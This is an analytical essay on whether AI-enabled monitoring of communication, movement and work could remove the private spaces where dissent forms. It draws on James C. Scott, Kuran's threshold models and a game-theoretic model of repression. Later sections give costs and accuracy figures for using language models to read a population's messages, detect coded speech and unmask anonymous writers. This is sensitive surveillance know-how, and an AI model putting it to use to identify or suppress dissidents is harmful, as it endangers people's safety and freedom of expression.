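# Pervasive monitoring and the disappearance of offstage spaces for dissent

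## What offstage spaces are and why surveillance threatens them

An offstage space is a physical or online setting where people can speak unobserved by those who hold power over them. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University, argued that slaves, serfs, peasants and workers have long used such settings to criticise those above them, and that open resistance grows out of what they say and arrange there. Governments and employers can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read messages, follow movements and measure work in quantities that no human staff could handle. It is unclear whether offstage spaces can survive this monitoring.

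Scott did his best-known fieldwork between 1978 and 1980 in a Malaysian rice-farming village of about seventy households, which he calls Sedaka. He and his family shared a house there with a well-to-do landlord, Haji Kadir. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) reports that villagers always addressed him as "Pak Haji", a title that honours the pilgrimage to Mecca. Behind his back they called him "Kadir Ceti", after a caste of Indian moneylenders, because he had taken much of his land from borrowers who could not repay him. Hamzah, a poor labourer next door, had worked for Haji Kadir more than for anyone else that season and expected the customary gift of rice after the harvest. He got nothing and complained to Scott. In public Hamzah still showed respect for his betters, though Scott says he did not always feel it.

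Scott doubted that the landlord even knew his own nickname. Better-off villagers had no need to hide their insults, and they mocked Razak, the poorest man in Sedaka, to his face. The poor depended on the good opinion of the rich for work, charity and help in illness, while the rich needed little from the poor.

### Public transcript, hidden transcript and everyday resistance

Scott later named the two ways of talking in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The public transcript is what subordinates and rulers say and do in each other's presence. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say and do among themselves, "beyond direct observation by powerholders", in the wording quoted by the blog Understanding Society in *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009). A conversation therefore stops being part of the hidden transcript once the landlord can overhear it, and the people in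 it will usually change what they say.

The distinction is also a reason to be careful when interpreting public deference, because it looks like consent. Scott thought outsiders regularly mistook one for the other, though some of his critics see more real resignation in deference than he did.

Subordinates act on the hidden transcript as well as voicing it. Scott uses the term "everyday resistance" for small, disguised acts such as foot-dragging, pilfering and false compliance, which need little formal organisation. His essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989) compares these quiet acts with open ones that have the same aim. For example, squatters may move onto an estate a few at a time instead of seizing it in an open land invasion, and soldiers may desert instead of confronting their officers in a mutiny.

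The villagers' resistance to the Islamic tithe shows how much such acts can achieve. The tithe was a tenth of the rice harvest. Villages collected it until 1960, when the provincial authorities took over. Some cultivators never registered their fields. Others understated their acreage or crop, delivered less than even the false figure required, or handed over damp rice mixed with straw and stones. In the local sample Scott examined, the state received less than a fifth of what the law demanded. Nobody rioted or petitioned, and Scott notes that the resistance would stay invisible unless someone compared actual yields with tithe receipts. Software that holds both sets of figures can make that comparison much faster than a clerk can.

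All of this depends on other people's silence. A slave who pilfers relies on the other slaves not to tell, and a poacher relies on the neighbours. In early eighteenth-century England, prosecutors who wanted to try a blacksmith for breaking down a new dam could not find one witness against him within five miles, according to a chapter by Scott that Claustrophobia Collective reposted as *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups* (2009).

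### Where people speak most freely

According to a summary of Scott's book in the online magazine Dissident Voice (2022), the hidden transcript is least inhibited when subordinates speak in places that control, surveillance and repression reach least, and among close confidants who have lived under the same domination.

The summary also ranks the audiences a slave might face, from those with whom speech is least free to those with whom it is most free: a harsh master or overseer, an indulgent one, white people with privileges but no direct authority over the slave, slaves and free black people generally, slaves of the same master, the slave's closest friends, and the immediate family. Privacy from power is therefore a matter of degree. Monitoring might silence talk across a whole plantation or factory but leave talk between husband and wife untouched. People would still share the grievance,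 but they would have trouble doing anything about it together.

Slave quarters came close to meeting both conditions. Scott writes that in the relative safety of their cabins, slaves could speak the words of anger and revenge that they held back in front of their masters (quoted in Understanding Society). Enslaved people in the American South also held secret religious meetings called "hush-arbors", often in the woods, where distance gave them some of the protection that walls gave elsewhere. A tavern is a weaker case because anyone can walk in, so its safety depends on speaking quietly and knowing who is at the table.

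Online settings separate the two conditions in a new way. The members of a private group chat may trust one another completely while their messages pass through a company's equipment. Ashley Lee (2022), who interviewed 61 youth activists, found that even in democracies such as the United States and Canada, young people, especially members of marginalised groups, keep part of their politics out of public view in response to digital surveillance and other forms of control.

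These settings all have an innocent reason to exist. Neighbours meet, families eat together, and people go to market. Scott argues that such ordinary gatherings give resistance both a structure and a cover, since the police find no leaders to arrest and no membership list to study. This was good protection against investigators who worked from lists, but it might be less effective against software that can reconstruct a list from records of who contacts whom.

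### From complaint to strike

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters for politics. On one old view, complaining behind the master's back is a safety valve, because people who have cursed the landlord over a drink feel less need to act against him. The sociologist Barrington Moore wrote that even fantasies of revenge can help preserve domination by using up energy in harmless talk. If so, a ruler who closed offstage spaces would make revolt more likely.

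In the chapter that Claustrophobia Collective reposted, Scott replies that in most of the psychological experiments he had seen, people who had suffered unjust treatment stayed angry unless they could strike directly at whoever was responsible. He adds that many revolts by slaves, peasants and serfs began during the carnivals that were supposed to relieve discontent. He concedes that the psychological findings are not conclusive, and says that the historical case for the safety valve had yet to be made and would require showing that rulers who allowed more harmless outlets faced less violence, other things being equal.

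His argument about discipline among subordinates seems stronger. A worker who curries favour with the boss must answer to the other workers afterwards. Factory hands shun colleagues who exceed the informal work norm, and prisoners beat informers. These sanctions work because rulers can rarely monitor everything subordinates do among themselves. Talking out of the boss's hearing relieves feelings, and it is also how people agree on what counts as betrayal and punish it.

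Scott applied the same reasoning to strikes in a December 2017 conversation, published by Stellan Vinthagen as *Interview with James C. Scott* (2020). Workers walk out, he said, because of their ties to the people they work beside and drink with. They talk all the time about how much they hate the bosses, how low the pay is and how dirty and dangerous the factory is. When a strike comes, whether a worker joins depends largely on their relationship with the strikers compared with the foreman. Scott allowed that a worker with starving children may stay at the machine. But he thought that no strike would happen without "the other nine-tenths of the iceberg", the solidarity that people had built up on uneventful days.

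He offered this as a general account and cited no strike records for it. The historical cases in his written work are better evidence, and several describe periods when surveillance lapsed. When an English bishopric with large woods stood vacant for six months, its tenants went after the timber and the deer. When a war drew the garrison out of a French province, tithe collections fell. Resistance clearly rose as enforcement weakened, but the effect of watching can't be separated from the effect of punishment in these cases, because gamekeepers and garrisons did both.

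Mass prosecution did not stop forest theft in nineteenth-century Germany, however. Prussia brought 207,000 prosecutions in the bad year of 1836, 150,000 of them for forest crimes. In Baden in 1842, there was one forest-crime conviction for every four inhabitants. Hungry people went on taking wood until, for a time, they overwhelmed the officials who were meant to stop them.

### Three targets of monitoring and three ways to lose a space

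Rulers and employers can monitor communication, movement and work, and Scott's examples depend on gaps in each. Complaint in a tavern requires that nobody report the words. A hush-arbor requires that people can walk to the woods unnoticed. Desertion also depends on unnoticed movement, and Scott describes it in The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again* as simply leaving, without making any public claim. Foot-dragging requires a supervisor who cannot measure effort closely. Scott quotes the advice that plantation labourers in Indonesia gave their children: work while the buyer of your labour is around, relax when he goes away, and always look busy for the inspectors. Software that records every task leaves workers no unobserved time in which to relax.

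The targets also overlap. Even if two workers encrypt their messages so that nobody else can read them, their phones' location records may still show that they met the evening before a walkout.

Subordinates can lose an offstage space in three ways:

- **Observation.** Rulers really do see or hear what happens there. If the members do not know it, they go on talking freely, and the damage appears later, when the police arrest them or the employer dismisses them.
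- **Belief in observation.** The members think that someone may be listening and guard their words. A camera with no cable behind it can have this effect, and so can a rumour about what a messaging company hands over.
- **Loss of trust.** The members come to suspect one another. No device need be present, because anyone at the table might be an informer, or might later show the conversation to somebody else.

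When people are watched, or believe they are, this undermines the first of Scott's conditions, a safe setting, while distrust undermines the second, safe company. Rulers have long tried to undermine both. According to Dissident Voice's summary of Scott, elites try to shrink the hidden transcript by taking away the places where people gather and by isolating individuals from one another.

One kind of loss can occur without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for all. A test of how accurately a program transcribes speech can help show what rulers could observe, but not whether anyone would fall silent. An experiment in which volunteers know they are being watched measures the effect of that belief, which would be the same if the watcher weren't paying attention. Distrust is harder to study in a laboratory because it builds up over years among people who know each other.

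### What would count as an answer

Scott wrote that rulers can rarely monitor the hidden transcript in full. He saw this as a practical limit and treated total observation as an extreme case. Forest guards did little to reduce poaching because there were too many places to poach and too many potential poachers. AI can ease that practical limit, since a program can go through records that no official would have had time to open, but it does not remove political limits. In Scott's judgement, the Malaysian authorities could have collected more of the tithe by hiring more staff and prosecuting thousands of cultivators. They held back because the ruling party was competing for Muslim votes.

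AI-enabled surveillance of communication, movement and work could remove the offstage spaces that dissent has depended on, but the existence of the cameras and software is not enough to show that it would. Convincing evidence would have to establish three connected points. First, the systems would have to identify critical talk, or the people who engage in it, accurately enough for rulers to act on the results. Second, people with a grievance would have to stop voicing it even to those they used to trust, whether from fear of the machines or of each other. Third, strikes, protests or quiet non-compliance would have to decline as a result, rather than because the grievance had eased.

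Dissent that continues under heavy monitoring would be evidence against the claim that monitoring eliminates offstage spaces, although its weight would depend on whether the dissenters had escaped the monitoring or simply accepted the risk. A lack of public protest is weak evidence either way, because contented and frightened people can behave alike in public. Monitoring may also eliminate only some offstage spaces, so that people can still talk safely with their families but not with their coworkers. Some hidden transcript would then remain, but workers could no longer use it to find out whether others would walk out with them.

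## Theories of dissent when no setting is unobserved

Scott considered what might happen if rulers closed every offstage space. In the fourth chapter of *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, he asked whether subordinates ever come to accept the order that keeps them down. He thought this rarely happened but allowed a few exceptions, including when rulers cut people off from each other and watch them closely.

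### Scott's limiting case

In the chapter, Scott argues against theories of false consciousness, which hold that subordinates misunderstand their own situation. In what he calls the "thick" version, the ruling class persuades subordinates to believe in the values that justify its rule. In the "thin" version, subordinates may dislike their position but conclude that it is natural and cannot change. Scott thought fear of punishment usually explained quiet behaviour better than either version.

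He also doubted that people who play a part for years come to believe in it. He drew on psychological research into reactance, the tendency to resist pressure on one's freedom to choose. In studies of persuasion, adding a threat to a message made people less likely to change their attitudes. A servant who has to bow every morning may therefore come to respect the master less.

*In the Crevices Between Submission and Revolution*, Dissident Voice's summary of Scott's book, lists the exceptional conditions under which subordinates may accept domination. One is that many of them can expect to hold power later, which encourages patience and helps explain why systems that rank people by age last so long. Scott's example was the daughter-in-law in a traditional Chinese household, who could expect to rule over her own daughter-in-law if she had a son. A promise of freedom in return for years of compliant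 service may have a similar effect. The exception relevant to surveillance is complete isolation combined with close observation, which leaves people no chance to talk things over or resist, even in disguise.

Scott's examples of people who were both isolated and observed came from small, closed institutions, such as certain prisons, thought-reform camps and psychiatric wards. He also discussed the Korean War camps in which Chinese and North Korean captors isolated prisoners and set them against each other. He was struck by how far the captors had to go to get confessions and propaganda broadcasts. These statements are also weak evidence that the prisoners believed what they said, because a confession is a public performance, and by Scott's own reasoning a frightened man's performance reveals little about his beliefs.

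He thought such conditions were rare because the large systems he studied could not function under them. Landlords and planters wanted labour, which brought people together in fields and quarters. Slaves, serfs and untouchables also had families and neighbours. Most had no prospect of becoming masters, so the hope of promotion did little to reconcile them to their place.

AI could make close observation much cheaper, but it does not by itself isolate anyone. A worker whose phone reports every message still eats with relatives and stands beside other workers. Scott's exception would apply to that worker only if the monitoring also stopped people from talking, or made them too suspicious of each other to say anything important.

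### The panopticon and the electric fence

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault based a model of modern power on the panopticon, a prison that the English reformer Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a central tower. Light from an outer window makes each prisoner visible to anyone in the tower, while blinds prevent the prisoners from seeing whether a guard is there. Since a guard may be looking at any moment, the prisoners police themselves even when the tower is empty. The walls between the cells also isolate the prisoners, which keeps them from plotting together. A monitored phone likewise exposes its user to unseen observers, but it doesn't isolate users from one another.

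Scott told Vinthagen that Foucault had influenced him deeply and that he could not have written *Seeing Like a State* without him. But he complained that Foucault promised a study of resistance and never produced one. Foucault described power as so dispersed and exact that a reader who believes all of it finds "no place to stand to resist". Scott describes this gap in Foucault's work fairly, but it does not refute Foucault. A society that leaves no place for resistance is at least conceivable, and pervasive monitoring is one way it might come about.

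Scott's better answer is a comparison with his own sheep, which he kept behind an electric fence. After a few shocks they stayed away from it, even when he sometimes forgot to switch the power back on for days. Dissident Voice reports that he accepted that symbols of power can keep working on people too after the power behind them has gone. But he thought tenants and sharecroppers differ from sheep because they keep testing the fence, by poaching and pilfering, and are capable of collective anger.

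Testing works much better when people can compare results. A tenant who takes firewood and gets away with it has learned something about the guards, but unless he can tell his neighbours, each of them has to run the same risk to find out. A ruler who depends on the mere possibility of observation can therefore keep the bluff going either by punishing often enough that people still believe it or by stopping them from telling each other who got away.

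### Speaking in disguise

People who cannot get away from their rulers may still criticise them in public. Scott pointed to a large class of public speech with a double meaning, including rumour, gossip, jokes, songs, folktales and euphemisms. Thought Provokers' *The Arts of Resistance*, a blog post of passages from his book, includes his explanation that subordinates deliberately make much of their political action cryptic, so that outsiders have to interpret it. It also includes "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask", his rule of thumb for public behaviour in general.

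The disguise can cover either the speaker or the message. An anonymous threat can be plainly worded because its writer relies on nobody knowing who sent it. A rumour also protects the speaker, since everyone who repeats it can claim to have heard it from someone else. Enslaved people in the American South disguised the message when they told Br'er Rabbit stories, in which a weak animal outwits strong ones. The teller was known, but a white listener could take the story as harmless entertainment while enslaved listeners heard something about their masters.

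Reliable identification would most weaken the disguises that hide the speaker. If a messaging service keeps records of who forwarded what to whom, investigators can trace a rumour back towards its source. They can identify the author of a threatening letter through the printer, the account or the camera above the postbox, even if the handwriting reveals nothing. Masks would also give people in crowds less protection.

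Ambiguity protects dissent under monitoring better than anonymity does, because knowing who told a joke does not settle what he meant by it. Ambiguity also protects subordinates who play dumb, exploiting their rulers' belief that they are stupid or lazy. A supervisor may know who misunderstood an instruction and still be unable to show that the misunderstanding was deliberate. But a long record weakens this defence if it shows that the worker carried out the same instruction correctly on forty earlier occasions.

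Some disguises work by separating a known speaker from responsibility for the words. In *Spirits of Resistance and Capitalist Discipline* (1987), the anthropologist Aihwa Ong described Malay factory women who were repeatedly seized by spirits on the factory floor. Everyone could see who was screaming, but people attributed the outburst to the spirit, and the woman got away from her workplace for a while. Ong interpreted the episodes as unconscious resistance to male supervisors and factory discipline, so they were not a deliberate tactic.

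All of these defences assume a ruler who needs some proof of intent, or who would look ridiculous prosecuting a folktale. A ruler willing to punish on suspicion does not have to decide what the joke meant. Ambiguity also makes speakers harder to understand, because listeners have to learn the hidden meaning, usually from friends. Internet users in China have developed many coded expressions in public view, which suggests that a wide audience can sometimes learn a code just by reading, but censors can learn it the same way.

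Disguised speech may therefore outlast private settings, at least for a time, as a way of expressing discontent, but it is much less useful for making plans. Workers who recognise a shared grievance in a song about a greedy rabbit still need another way to agree on which morning to stay away from work.

### Is there a belief behind the performance?

The argument so far assumes that subordinates hold private opinions and hide them. Several of Scott's critics thought this was wrong, or at least far too simple.

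In *Everyday metaphors of power*, Mitchell (1990) criticized Scott's *Weapons of the Weak*. He argued that studies of power rest on a single metaphor, in which power either persuades the mind or coerces the body. This metaphor depends on an everyday picture of the person as a mind that stays free while the body obeys. Mitchell thought that modern methods of domination produce this picture and that scholars then take it for granted. A reader commenting on a review of Scott's later book in Understanding Society recalled Mitchell also arguing that when peasants limit themselves to petty acts because they believe exploitation is inevitable, their resignation is already a form of the ideological control that Scott denied.

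In a 1991 review of *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, the sociologist Charles Tilly asked why subordinates comply and set out several possible answers. They may be secretly resisting all the time, as Scott held. They may get something in return for their obedience, or pursue esteem and other things they value in ways that tie them to the system. Force and inertia may keep them compliant, and rebellion may do them more harm than they can bear. Several of these answers can be true together, and most of them do not require subordinates to hold a suppressed critique. Some workers who stay quiet under monitoring may therefore have no dissent to voice if it stops.

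Susan Gal, a linguistic anthropologist, objected to Scott's treatment of speech in a 1995 review quoted at length in languagehat's *Language and the “Arts of Resistance”*. She said he linked emotions directly to selves, as if culture had no part in forming them, and equated power with the freedom to express them without restraint. She cited societies where the powerful must hold back because restraint marks their superiority. Wolof nobles in West Africa speak inarticulately, even ungrammatically, and high-status Javanese mute their gestures. She also pointed to speakers of low-status dialects, who may resist the standard language by keeping their own dialect and yet regard it as inferior. A single sentence can then express both defiance and submission, without the speaker privately holding a purely oppositional view.

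The best reply on Scott's behalf does not rely on the idea of a true inner self. *Truth and the Ghost Library* (2020), a personal notebook entry, observes that Scott took care not to present hidden transcripts as the "true selves" of the oppressed. He described another social order with its own pressures to conform, including the punishment of informers. Public and hidden transcripts are both performances for an audience, and Scott's theory needs only the observable claim that people say different things to different audiences. The entry still suggests that the more hidden talk is, the more sincere it tends to be, which is plausible, but the theory does not require it.

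Gal might not accept this defence, since she complained that Scott often denies in one place what he has asserted in another. But it does answer the core of Mitchell's objection, and it implies that surveillance could do more harm. If individuals already had a finished critique, they could keep it to themselves for years and voice it when the monitoring stopped, but if they work it out by talking, losing those conversations would leave each person with a vaguer and more private unhappiness. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a wage dispute, where everyone can read the payslip, and a challenge to something like caste or monarchy, where people need help to imagine an alternative.

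### Preference falsification and the second protester

The economist Timur Kuran starts from the model of the individual that Mitchell distrusted, in which a person has a private preference and a public one. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure leads people to express a view in public that they don't hold in private. In his theory, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying about what they want. Joining the opposition becomes less dangerous as more people openly oppose the government, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition they need to see before they will join.

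Threshold models of protest go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work in the 1970s. Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9, one each, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before they join. The person with threshold 0 protests alone, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

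If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first person still goes out, but nobody is willing to be second, and the protest stops at one. Nine people are exactly as unhappy as before, and the tenth is only slightly more cautious. If the first person is removed instead, and the second person's threshold is back at 1, nobody protests. An observer comparing the three towns would see a mass protest, a single protester and complete calm, and might wrongly conclude that opinion in them was very different.

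This explains why revolutions can surprise almost everyone, as Kuran argued of Eastern Europe in 1989. Scott noticed the same suddenness, and says in a passage in Thought Provokers that the powerless usually pose, which lulls elites into a false sense of security, and that neither elites nor social scientists know the hidden transcript that gives mass defiance its energy. In Kuran's theory, the protesters themselves may be surprised, because each knows only their own threshold.

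It also creates a difficulty for Scott, because the first ten people never spoke in private. They only had to see the square, and the protest grew in public. If real uprisings work like that, a government could listen to every private conversation and still face an uprising, as long as somebody was willing to start and others could see it.

Private talk makes a difference when the chain has a gap. In the town where the protest stopped at one, two people now have a threshold of 2. If they meet beforehand and learn this, they can agree to go together. Each then has the two companions they require, the lone protester and the other. With three people in the street, the person with threshold 3 joins them, and the protest again reaches ten. The conversation makes no one braver, but surveillance that prevented it would have kept nine people at home.

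Talking would not help the third town as easily. Its nine remaining people have thresholds from 1 to 9, so no group of them can agree to go out together and satisfy every member. In a pair, each person has one companion, but at least one of them wants two or more. In any larger group, too, someone wants more companions than the group provides. The conversation would have to make somebody braver, perhaps through a promise to look after the family of anyone the police arrest. Removing a single willing person can therefore do more damage than frightening one slightly, if the government can find the right person. The political scientist Xu Xu's theory of repression treats digital surveillance as a way to find that person.

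The example is greatly simplified. Real people do not have a fixed threshold for joining a protest, and they care who is protesting as well as how many. Kuran also describes a slower, bleaker process. When people falsify their preferences for a long time, they stop hearing the arguments against the existing order, and a later generation may not think of them. Kuran's account begins with intact private opinions but ends close to Scott's limiting case, through decades of public conformity rather than sealed cells.

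### When both sides get better tools

Scott and Kuran say little about how a government responds when technology makes organising easier. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, the political scientists Dragu and Lupu (2020) used game theory to model that response. The model covers preventive repression, meaning monitoring, censorship and other measures that stop an opposition from organising, but not the shooting and mass arrests that may follow once a crowd has formed.

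In the model, a government chooses a level of repressive effort, *r*, at the same time as an opposition group chooses a level of organising effort, *p*. More repression raises the probability *S(r)* that the group never becomes established. If it does become established, more organising raises the probability *G(p)* that it brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − *S(r)*] × *G(p)*. Each side's payoff is 1 for winning or 0 for losing, minus an amount that rises with its own effort. Better technology, *t*, makes that amount rise more slowly for both sides.

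A government that expects more organising represses more, while an opposition that expects more repression organises less because its efforts are more likely to fail. Better technology therefore always increases repression, because it makes repression easier and gives the government more reason to pre-empt an opposition that can also organise more easily. Its effect on organising can be positive or negative, since easier messaging encourages organising but the expectation of tighter control discourages it. Dragu and Lupu call this discouragement a strategic chilling effect.

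They work through a simple version in which *S(r)* = *r*, *G(p)* = *p*, and the costs are *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government does best by setting *r* = *tp*, and the opposition by setting *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), which produce these values:

| Technology (*t*) | Chance the opposition never organises (*r*) | Opposition effort (*p*) | Chance the government falls |
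|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.30 | 3% |

The government is in most danger when *t* is about 0.58, and further progress beyond that point makes it safer. Dragu and Lupu describe this as the point where the opposition starts to reduce its effort, but in their equations that happens later, at *t* = 1. Between these two values, dissidents work harder as *t* rises but are less likely to succeed. The opposition makes the same effort in the rows for 0.5 and 2, yet the government is four times as likely to fall in the first.

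In Dragu and Lupu's model, even a technology that helps only the opposition increases preventive repression, because the government reacts to the stronger threat. A government would prefer to block such a technology, and Dragu and Lupu suggest that a new messaging app may sometimes fit this description. A government would always welcome a technology that helps only the state, and their example is automated facial recognition. A state that can choose will tend to end up with technology that helps only itself, and its risk of falling then declines steadily as that technology improves.

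If these theories are right, movements such as Solidarity in communist Poland should become less likely to appear, other things being equal. Researchers who study only the movements that did appear would miss this decline, since groups that the police stopped early leave little trace. A fall in police shootings of protesters would also be ambiguous, because it could mean there were fewer protests.

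Some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Dragu and Lupu assume that more repressive effort works better, that technology makes repression easier, and that repression creates no new anger. The government in the model never arrests a harmless person by mistake, and it needs nothing from its subjects except that they fail to overthrow it. The opposition is a single actor that already knows what it wants, so the model leaves out the stage in which dissenters find each other. Scott's workers used the tavern for this, and two of Kuran's ten needed a conversation. Including that stage might increase the effect of surveillance in the model, while including backlash might reduce it.

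Dragu and Lupu also discuss how preference falsification prevents rulers from telling loyalty from fear. In 1988, after fifteen years of repression, Augusto Pinochet called a referendum on extending his rule of Chile, confident of winning. He lost, having underestimated both how many Chileans disapproved of him and how well the opposition could coordinate. Dragu and Lupu suggest that searchable digital communication may ease this problem for rulers, because a government can let people complain, learn from what they write and suppress only attempts to organise.

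That gives a ruler a reason to leave some offstage spaces apparently undisturbed and listen in secret. Dragu and Lupu point out in a note that governments use both secrecy and display, concealing much of their digital surveillance but posting soldiers conspicuously in public places on sensitive anniversaries. Their model does not cover when a government would choose one or the other, which they leave to later work.

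## Tests of what AI can read, identify and infer

Dragu and Lupu's model represents technology by a single number, *t*, but a real ruler needs several abilities: reading what people write, working out who wrote it, recognising faces, and finding out who knows whom. Researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others, and success at one is little evidence of success at another.

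### Human attention as the old limit

Before computers could interpret text, surveillance depended on how many people a ruler could pay or pressure to listen. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited more heavily than almost anyone. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and, depending on the count, between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. At the same ratios, a country of 100 million would need about 550,000 employees and more than a million informers.

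Electronic collection increased the amount of material gathered but not the number of people reading it. The journalist James Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the agency collected far more than it could analyse. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, it could show only that the system had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball adds that London has cameras everywhere, but nobody watches what they record.

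Language models can do much of this reading. Suppose 100 million people each send and receive 7,000 tokens of text a day. A token is a word or a fragment of one, so this is roughly 5,250 English words, a generous allowance. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 21 minutes to read one person's messages for the day, so reading everybody's would take 4.4 million people working eight-hour shifts.

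At $0.10 per million tokens, which some companies already charged for small models in 2025, a program could read the whole population's daily messages for $70,000. A strong current model costs much more. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents, when the documents average 751 words and the model explains each verdict in writing. One person's daily messages would make up about seven such documents and cost 19 cents to read. For the whole population that is about $19 million a day, or $7 billion a year, which a rich state could afford and a poor one probably could not.

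A government could also run the cheap model on everything and the expensive one on the most suspicious 1%, for about $260,000 a day. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would cut the $19 million to about $110,000. But the rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

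These sums cover only the cost of reading the messages, not of collecting or storing them, and they apply only if the ruler can get the messages in readable form.

### Reading disguised speech

Using AI to monitor what people write achieves little if they write in ways it misunderstands. Chinese-speaking customers who want to warn each other about a restaurant without provoking its owner sometimes write "newspaper eat" in a review. The Chinese for "not tasty" is *bu hao chi*, which sounds like *bao chi* when spoken quickly, and *bao* can mean newspaper. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of them coded in ways like this, and asked five language models to pick out the coded ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of them, but a third of the reviews it picked out were not coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly picked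 out fewer reviews but missed more of the coded ones.

About one in nine reviews in this collection was coded. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews and found only 19 coded ones, or one in 284. False alarms would therefore make up a much larger share of the reviews a model flagged in ordinary use than they did in the test.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, which two people had labelled. Always answering "not coded" would have been right 55% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 78.5% of the time, and 84.3% when its instructions included a list of the ways people disguise meaning. On 800 Chinese reviews from Wan and colleagues' project, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time without the list and 70% with it, compared with 72% and 81% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

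With the list, GPT-5.4 caught 95% of posts that used a reversible code, such as a word spelled backwards, and 93% of those that used metaphors. It caught only 76% of those that used roundabout descriptions and 71% of those that used an ordinary word or sign that had taken on a new meaning within a group. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what a ruler could do now.

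Developers are also working on political disguises. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for Chinese-language models, lists ways to rewrite "violations of Core Socialist Value" to make them harder to spot. The methods include historical allusion, exaggerated praise, homophones, and questions that lead readers to draw the forbidden conclusion themselves. Most of them resemble the disguises that Scott described.

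Detecting that a post is coded is easier than working out what it means. Neither test of coded posts dealt specifically with political dissent, and both used codes public enough for the people labelling the data to understand. If three workers agree in person that "choir practice" means a walkout, the message alone doesn't reveal their plan, though a program with years of their messages might infer that none of them is in a choir. Firoozfar and colleagues also point out that knowing how someone encoded a message does not reveal why. The ambiguity that protected Scott's storytellers therefore still offers some protection, mainly to people who can meet first to agree on a code.

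### Naming an anonymous writer

Anonymity seems to protect writers much less than ambiguity does. Desai and colleagues gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. One test used 15,136 reviews that anonymous experts had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The organisers had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote each one, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer in 55% of cases. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised the figure from 55% to 76%.

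The same model identified the account behind 31% of 1,258 comments on the discussion site Reddit. It identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time. The pattern was similar for fiction, where the model named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 reader ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. The model was recognising people whose writing was probably in its training data.

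Most of the people Scott wrote about have published little or nothing, so the ability tested here is more of a threat to a dissident blogger than to a farm labourer. For people who have published, the threat is greater than average accuracy alone would indicate, because the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so an investigator could act on those answers and ignore the rest.

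Rewriting a text with AI only partly hides who wrote it. On Reddit comments, it reduced the success rate of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 17% to 10%. Refusals also offered little protection, since Fable 5.2 named someone for 93% of the documents.

Obscure people may still be identifiable if an investigator has something to compare their words with. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the rest to a language model that could search the web. The model identified 67% of the users, and nine out of ten of its answers were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

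In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They matched 45% of the profiles, with one wrong answer in a hundred. An older method, based on fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages, matched 0.1%. People who wrote more were easier to find. The team also split each film fan's Reddit activity into two artificial accounts and tried to match them, this time allowing one wrong answer in ten. It succeeded for 3% of those who mentioned one film in both halves and for 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

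Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts may care less about anonymity than most, so their method would probably identify a smaller share of real dissidents. They expect the rate of wrong answers to be more representative. A state also has advantages they lacked, such as the power to demand subscriber records from a phone company, and may then not need to identify people from their writing.

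### Faces, movements and friends

The evidence on faces is older and comes mostly from government laboratories. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition programs on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Most of the photographs were portraits and police photographs, with the person facing the camera in good light.

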